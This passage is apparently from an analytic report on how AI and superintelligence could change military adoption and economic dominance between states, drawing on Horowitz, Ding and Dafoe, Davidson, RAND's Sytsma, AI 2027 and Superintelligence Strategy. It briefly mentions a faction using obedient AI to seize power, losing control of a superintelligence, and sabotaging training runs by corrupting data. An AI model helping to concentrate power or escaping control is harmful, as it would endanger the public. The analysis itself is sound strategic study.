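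Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that warfare has entered an era of "precise mass", in which AI and autonomy help make large numbers of weapons accurate. Russia and Ukraine both make drones in huge numbers. Both changed how they fight within about three years, but neither won the war as a result. If a superintelligence improved both sides' drones at about the same time, it could transform the battlefield without much changing the balance of power.

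The United States has had mixed results with cheap drones. Its Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades costing about $100,000 each. The LUCAS attack drone did much better. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, copied it from an Iranian design and won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. The drone flew in combat less than a year later. Having a working design to copy helped, as it did in East Asia's factories.

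### New classes of weapon

New kinds of weapon take much longer, even when the military is in a hurry. The US Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 after an urgent request in 2011. It flew in 2013, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to drop it in 2024. THAAD, a missile defence system, was deployed in 2008, 16 years after the first contract. Its manufacturer blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control.

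If AI had designed the Fire Scout in an afternoon, it might have saved a year before the first flight. The other six years went to further development and operational and safety assessments. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, so fewer tests would fail, and it could run some tests in simulation. But the services would still want to see the aircraft fly in bad weather and land on a moving ship before they relied on it.

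### Why armies can be faster than firms, and slower

Armed forces have some advantages over firms in adopting technology. One buyer can order everybody to use the same system. The system doesn't have to make a profit, so a government can pay for something that barely works if it might win a battle. And an enemy punishes delay much more severely than a competitor does. Steckler reports that some senior Ukrainians at first resisted small piloted drones, and later the fibre-optic kind, because they seemed low-tech. They gave in because they would otherwise have lost more territory.

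Bad ideas can last for years when armed forces have no enemy to fight. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. Units began leaving the Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion partly for continuing to pair the two aircraft. The Army also took 12 years to settle on a new fitness test.

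The obstacles are partly technical. The Pentagon can't train models on secret data in a commercial data centre, and accrediting its own data centres often takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years for classified ones. Officials are trying to shorten the delays. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that choosing a supplier now takes days instead of months, but that was only one of the delays.

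Testing is harder to speed up safely. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office by roughly half. Less testing saves time only if the systems work. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three crew, even though the Patriot had been tested for decades. Skipping tests can also slow adoption, because commanders may refuse to use a system they don't trust.

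Command authority also slows the military use of AI. American targeting rules require positive identification of a target, an estimate of civilian harm, and legal review before a commander approves a strike. A government could relax these rules or let an AI do the checking, but that would hand over decisions that officers have spent their careers learning to make, and many would object.

Steckler thinks a total war with an equally powerful opponent would lower most of these barriers, because politicians and generals would accept more risk. It would not remove the shortage of parts or the difficulty of making thousands of systems work together. He also warns that such a war might not last long enough for the United States to adapt.

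China's armed forces publish far less about what they use, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can't judge how well its systems would work in one. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that American procurement can't match how fast China adapts through "military-civil fusion", its policy of tying civilian industry to the armed forces. By Steckler's figures, Chinese companies hold more than 80 percent of the world drone market, which would matter a great deal in a long war. He also reports that China is training soldiers to fight against AI by corrupting its data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms, which costs little money and doesn't require China to have the better AI.

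### Horowitz: cost and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

| Innovation | Money | Organisational change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The major powers moved further ahead of other states |
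| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies chose to counter carriers with submarines and missiles |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

The aircraft carrier shows why the inventor of a technology doesn't always benefit most from it. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had invested less in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield.

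Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expected Maven to be fairly easy to adopt because software that scans drone video doesn't threaten any high-ranking group of officers. He thought that replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap ones would be much harder. Eight years later, his predictions look about right, since Maven has spread widely and Replicator fell far short of its goals. The Shadow programme also fits, since the Army treated the drone as a way to help helicopter pilots see more.

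The article deals only with narrow AI, but the theory suggests that officers would readily accept a superintelligent adviser, since that changes little about who is in charge. Using superintelligence to command forces, or to design an army with few human pilots and tank crews, could bring much larger gains but would meet far more resistance. A weaker state with less to lose might be more willing to make these changes.

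Horowitz also expects a lead to be short if private companies develop the important technology, because they sell it widely and their competitors copy it. A lead would last longer if the key systems came from secret military research or needed more computing power than most countries could afford. Superintelligence could easily meet one of these conditions at first.

### How long electricity took

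In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change warfare over decades, through many small applications and through industry's greater capacity to produce weapons. They reject the idea that such technologies spread quickly to every army, and argue that the change favours armed forces that can draw on strong civilian industry and a large pool of skilled people.

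Their main case is electricity. Armed forces used it mostly for radio, searchlights and controlling guns, not for the death rays people imagined around 1900. Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio sets in 1900 but only a patchy global network in 1914. Germany's air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

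Russia shows why civilian industry mattered. Its navy had excellent electric mines, and its army sponsored research and trained scientists, but the country had no leading electrical company of its own and imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio, and they captured about 100,000 men. Russia came closer to matching Britain in submarines, which relied much less on a broad industrial base, so general backwardness is less likely to explain its failure with electricity.

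Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect could take until around the 2050s. They caution that AI's autonomy, or a different kind of international rivalry, could change this.

Power could also shift before the 2050s because a limited lead in the right application can matter long before a technology has spread across most military uses, which is the stage the 2050s date marks. At the time of Tannenberg, 26 years after Hertz's experiment, even the leading armed forces were only partly electrified, but Russia's lack of communications still contributed to its disastrous defeat. Britain's tracking of German radio signals also helped defeat the U-boats in the First World War.

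Ukraine has used drones built with cheap commercial technology to hold off a much larger country, which gives some support to Horowitz, who thought such levelling was possible. But the drones still depend on Chinese parts, which gives some support to Ding and Dafoe.

### If the AI supplied the skills

Ding and Dafoe emphasise a wide supply of engineers over a few star researchers. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills could earn $100, so the Army struggled to keep its electricians. The Pentagon has the same problem with AI engineers, and a security clearance takes most of a year. A superintelligence would largely remove this staffing problem because it could give every unit its own expert, and the only limit would be the supply of secure chips.

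Much else in their account would still hold. An AI could have taught the Russian army to encrypt its messages, but it could not have supplied thousands of telephones when the army had only 25. Military data has similar gaps today. Steckler quotes a navy official who said the fleet captured only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. A superintelligence could label and organise whatever data exists, but it could not recover readings that nobody stored.

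Officers might resist superintelligence even more than they resisted radio, which let an admiral interfere with a captain's decisions, because a superintelligence might make better decisions than both. Governments would also have good reason to be wary of giving control of weapons to a system they couldn't fully check.

With superintelligence, armed forces would probably depend on civilian industry less for engineers and more for computing power and factories. The Pentagon already depends on private AI companies. Its main targeting system was using Anthropic's Claude in early 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on Claude's use. A state could avoid depending on AI companies by building its own superintelligence, but it would still need chips, electricity and data centers.

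So the forecast of the 2050s is much less convincing for software that runs on existing equipment, where skills and organisation cause most of the delay, though it remains more convincing for anything that requires large numbers of new machines.

### Which effects need factories first

A superintelligence could improve military intelligence, planning and targeting without any growth in the wider economy, because it would use ships, aircraft and missiles the country already had. This could matter a great deal in a short war, but the gain would shrink as stocks ran down. Suppose an air force has 10,000 precision missiles and its factories make 1,000 a year. If it fired 100 a day, it would run out in a little over three months. If better targeting let it fire 300 a day, it would run out in about five weeks, and factory output would then limit it to fewer than three a day.

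After the Iran war, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, similarly said the military was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. AI could help find gaps in those supply chains, but manufacturers would still have to make the missiles.

Building drones in large numbers takes factories, but not an economic boom. Six million drones at $1,000 each would cost $6 billion, about 0.02 percent of American GDP. Parts are a bigger problem than money. American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told reporters that building drones without them was "literally 100 times more expensive". That is probably an extreme case, but the United States would need new suppliers of motors, batteries and simple chips before it could build drones on this scale.

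New classes of weapon need dedicated production lines and years of testing. A large country could pay for them without faster economic growth, as with the missile defence system discussed earlier.

Broad industrial strength matters most in a long war between large powers. American industry made more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe attribute this mass production partly to the electrification of factories. If AI had transformed a state's military headquarters but not its industry, the state would have to win such a war early or find allies who could supply it.

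## Models and scenarios of rivalry between states

A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone if its economy could grow until its rivals no longer mattered. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He asks only whether the economics could work, and sets aside the possibility that other states would intervene by force.

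### How a lead could widen by itself

Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow 2 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. The gap widens only if a larger economy grows faster, which could happen once extra output pays for extra machine workers. Davidson uses the equation

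Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k measures how strongly growth depends on size. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two blocs have outputs of 60 and 40 and the larger starts out growing 18 percent a year, the smaller starts at 12 percent.

| Years | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
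|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 3 | 130 | 63 | 68 percent |
| 5 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 5.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

The smaller bloc's output can never pass 120, because the larger bloc's output is infinite by then. Real growth would level off before that, and the size of the final lead depends on when it does. If both economies returned to ordinary growth after three years, the larger bloc's share of world output would have risen by only eight percentage points. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output.

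### Trade and self-sufficiency

In recent history, large rich countries have not consistently outgrown small ones, partly because small countries trade and use the same technology as large ones. Davidson accepts that trading partners grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could in principle trade with each other and outgrow it.

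His argument therefore works only if a country or bloc starts with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already produce that much, and he thinks leadership in AI could lift the United States above half without them. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure is about right if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 25:75 to 200:75, since a share that is already a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold. Britain, though, started from a tiny share and never came close to producing half of the world's output.

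Davidson isn't convinced that dependence on trade would stop a leading country from pulling ahead. No country makes everything it needs, and if trade stopped, American firms would have to reinvent the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But he imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves their shares of world output unchanged, and everyone recovers quickly if growth is fast enough. A leader could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

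But in his example, both blocs lose the same share of their output. If a break cut the larger bloc's output by two thirds and the smaller bloc's by one third, their outputs would fall from 60 and 40 to 20 and about 27, and the smaller bloc would pull ahead instead.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, that followers can copy leaders. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. AI has spread in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques from American companies. Customers can also train their own models on the output of a model they rent, and take apart any robot they buy.

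If the United States led in AI, its own companies would help spread robot production to other countries. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by advising, for example, a German manufacturer on how to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that profit American firms.

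Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely scenario is that an American-led bloc extends today's export controls on AI chips so that it outgrows authoritarian states. In another scenario, a small group seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to control trade.

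Copying might also be too slow to matter. Spies, leakers and engineers who dismantle foreign products work at human speed. If they need 18 months to reproduce a machine while the leader makes ten years' worth of progress every year, their copy is 15 years' worth of progress behind when it is finished. And once AI does most of the research, fewer people know secrets worth stealing.

This reply is strong if the rival lacks good AI, but much weaker if the rival is six months behind. The rival's AI would speed up copying too, and copying starts with more clues than inventing does. The rival could also catch up in software if improvements levelled off before the leader's factories had multiplied. Suppose the leader's software levels off after a year, the rival matches it six months later, and robots double every two years. The leader's stock of robots would have grown by less than 70 percent over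 those 18 months. If robots doubled every month instead, it would have grown more than 250,000-fold.

### Would allies stay together?

People might refuse to join a bloc that aims to outgrow everyone else, because some of its members could later band together and outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to their partners.

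He doubts that this would prevent it, because members might trust each other if they share an ideology such as liberal democracy, and a single country has a government that can stop half of its economy from splitting off. The second point seems right, but it doesn't help an alliance. Even if Japan or Germany shared all of America's values, it could still want a guarantee that it would not be dropped next.

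### Space, companies and nuclear weapons

A country with a temporary economic lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than its rivals could ever get on Earth. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output but will lose that lead once technology stops improving and others catch up. If it claims 90 percent of the solar system's energy first, the others can draw on only the remaining 10 percent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim more than 60 percent of space.

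Davidson also considers a single company that owns $1 trillion of productive capital and has a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion of capital. To overtake the rest of the world, the company's capital would have to double nine times in those nine months. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He would bet against this scenario, although he later added that it looked more plausible if the company's AI had already improved far beyond AGI.

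A country's economy could outgrow the rest of the world's without giving that country control over other states. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate Russian policy, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons. A large enough economic lead might eventually pay for a way to defeat that arsenal, though rivals could see it being built.

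### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's equation puts the whole economy into one number. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, instead follows a leader and a follower through three separate gaps:

- the quality of their AI;
- how much work AI does in their economies;
- the chips, data centres and power available to run it.

The gaps widen one another. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. But each gap also tends to shrink as the follower imitates and invests. A state has a decisive economic advantage when the feedback outweighs this catching up, so that its early lead keeps growing until the rival can no longer close it.

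An intelligence explosion is one way to get there, but Sytsma's equations allow others. If hardware is plentiful, the lead widens without an explosion when

(gain in AI quality from use) × (gain in use from AI quality) > (catch-up rate in quality) × (catch-up rate in use)

Suppose both gaps would shrink 20 percent a year if left alone. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead widens if both gains exceed 0.2 a year. If hardware is scarce, the leader can still widen its lead by spending its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can afford to.

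Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. He varied the length of the leader's head start and how quickly investment responds to opportunity, and drew most of the other numbers at random from wide ranges. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A leader that started with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

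| Leader's head start | Runs with a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs with a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 percent | 39 percent |
| 6 months | 53 percent | 45 percent |
| 12 months | 57 percent | 46 percent |
| 24 months | 62 percent | 58 percent |

The total is 2,024 runs, or about half. In another fifth, the two sides were converging. In the rest, they were diverging, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only 30 percent higher after 20 years.

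This result depends so much on the ranges that it should not be read as a 50 percent chance of dominance. The parameter that determines whether a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero means an intelligence explosion, so about 62 percent of the runs contained one by assumption. Based on Sytsma's totals, the leader reached the 100-fold gap in roughly 78 percent of those runs, but in only about 5 percent of the others.

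The top of that range is also hard to defend. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain never spreads to the follower. These figures imply extra growth of about 50 percent a year (continuously compounded) in the leader's technology. But the model multiplies the logarithmic gap between leader and follower by 0.50, so the leader's extra growth accelerates as the gap widens. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 1.65 times as good as the follower's. With steady extra growth of 50 percent, it would be about 245 times as good after ten years. In the model, the feedback alone would raise that multiple to a number with more than 30 digits.

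In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma still gives a median time to dominance of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three. Without one, the median was about 14.5 years.

### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader's income is five times its own. One, which he calls full-stack denial, slows the leader's AI research and restricts its hardware supply. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of foreign markets, so it spreads less widely and learns less from use. The table shows the share of 100-fold gaps that the strong version of each response prevented within the 20 years.

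| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Ecosystem containment | 1 percent | 19 percent |

Denial works much better without an explosion because the leader then depends on steady investment, which others can obstruct. However, the column for the no-explosion case is based on only about 80 runs. With an explosion, it helps to act early, and strong denial near the start prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps.

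Sytsma concludes that early, weak action beats late, strong action, but his results support this less consistently than he suggests. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of fairly early starting points. In practice, a country with a fifth of the leader's income would also find it hard to restrict the leader's hardware. It might manage if it controlled an essential mineral or machine, or had powerful allies, but the model has only two blocs and so includes no outside allies.

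The biggest limitation is that AI in the model can replace human labour perfectly, so no weak links remain, even in physical work. Sytsma works out the algebra for imperfect substitution and finds that dominance is still possible, because the drag from human labour shrinks as AI spreads. But his algebra covers only elasticities above one. Under the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, if the follower's AI contributes as much labour as its people do, a leader with unlimited AI would have only twice the follower's effective labour. The leader would need better technology across the whole economy to approach a 100-fold gap.

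Sytsma lists other simplifications: the model assumes that AI stays under control, compares incomes rather than military power, and keeps the strength of each feedback constant for 20 years. If followers copied faster the further they fell behind, the gap would be very large but finite instead of widening endlessly.

### The arms race in AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), rivalry between the United States and China speeds up AI development. By mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is six months behind the American leader. Beijing begins to nationalise AI research, gathers the computing power at one huge site, and plans to steal an American model. In the summary that blogger and co-writer Scott Alexander gives in *Introducing AI 2027*, China then steals the model, both countries cut corners on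 safety to stay ahead, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029.

In the story, each government sets up special economic zones where robots can build factories without the usual permits. Converted car plants are soon making a million robots a month, and the zones' economy would double in less than a year if it stood alone. Fear of the other side creates the political will to mobilise fast, and also makes it dangerous to stop. In the more hopeful of the two endings, a committee of officials and company leaders controls the American superintelligence and makes a deal with China's weaker one, which gets resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

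The scenario is best read as a chain of assumptions, and its writers present it only as their best guess. They say their forecasts become much less certain after 2026, and that the leap in 2027 from AI that does most of an engineer's job to AI that beats people at everything could be up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

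Some of the early details have held up well. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models, which are mostly Chinese, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. In the story, the leading company has $35 billion of revenue in 2026, and OpenAI was reportedly earning at nearly twice that rate by September. None of this tests the later part of the story, in which robots transform the economy.

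That part is the most doubtful. A million robots a month would be 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030 with aggressive expansion. They assume human engineers, whereas the scenario has superintelligent ones, but someone would still have to manufacture parts such as gears. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a government can waive building permits in a zone much more easily than it can reorganise the hospitals and banks outside it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander sets out the sceptical view that shortages of computing power slow AI development, while factory building times and regulation slow its use. Anyone who takes both obstacles seriously would expect the changes to take much longer than they do in the scenario.

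In *A 2032 takeoff story*, one such version, AI companies mainly compete for customers from 2026 to 2028, because more users bring more money, computing power and data, much as in Sytsma's feedback from use to quality. China, 15 years behind in chipmaking machines, starts advancing at twice ASML's original speed. At that rate it would reach today's frontier in seven and a half years, but it would need 15 years to draw level with ASML if ASML kept advancing at its old pace.

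Games can show how people might behave in such a race. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run states and AI companies, has a fuller public record. In 2024, its organisers published lessons from 43 sessions, finding that races tended to be destabilising and that avoiding disaster depended heavily on cooperation. Players can reveal mistakes and temptations that a planner missed, but a game can't show how fast robots would multiply, because its designers set that rate in the rules.

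### Rivalry can slow growth too

Davidson's equation implies that rivalry slows growth. If the blocs of 60 and 40 traded freely and grew as one economy of 100, growth would start at 30 percent a year, instead of 18 percent in the larger bloc and 12 percent in the smaller. Their combined output would grow tenfold in three years, whereas the larger bloc alone would take five. A leader that cuts off its rival to gain a larger share therefore takes two years longer to grow tenfold.

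Export controls involve a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. In *AI 2027*, they leave China with smuggled chips, older chips, and domestic chips that are about three years behind. They can't prevent clever engineering, as DeepSeek showed. But Sytsma points out that matching a rival's best model doesn't close the gap in data centres, so a follower might have equally good AI but be able to run much less of it. The controls also cost the exporter sales that could have paid for hardware, and give the follower a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

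Sabotage could slow both sides. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the rival could use its system to dominate everyone or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They therefore expect other states to disable the project before it is finished. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

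The attacker's options would range from spying to open force. Its hackers could secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished AI was mediocre, or openly attack a data centre's cooling and power. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

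The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state that tries for superintelligence and fails may lose only its data centres rather than its cities. A government that saw a one-in-five chance of finishing undetected might well take the risk. Sabotage can also fail to stop a programme. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. The attacker also has to act in time. Alexander imagines that America is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, and that everybody realises this in advance. Chinese leaders might then have to choose between accepting defeat, striking the data centres and seeking a deal. Bombing a nuclear power's territory could itself start a war, which the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

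Agreed limits would be safer if both sides could check them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. But they think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code in a data centre and, to protect secrets, report only whether a forbidden model was being built there. They also want large data centres far from cities, and an understanding that neither side will try to make its data centres invulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to something similar in 1972, when they limited their missile defences.

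A limit on computing power would need constant tightening. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year, a cap meant to hold AI at its present level would have to fall to a third after one year and to a ninth after two. Each cut would make cheating easier, because a secret project would need fewer chips to exceed the cap.

Both sabotage and treaties would delay the development of more capable AI much more than the use of existing systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want attackers and inspectors to spare data centres that only serve ordinary customers, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. While it lasted, firms could keep reorganising around the AI they already had, so the economy might change before the balance of power did.
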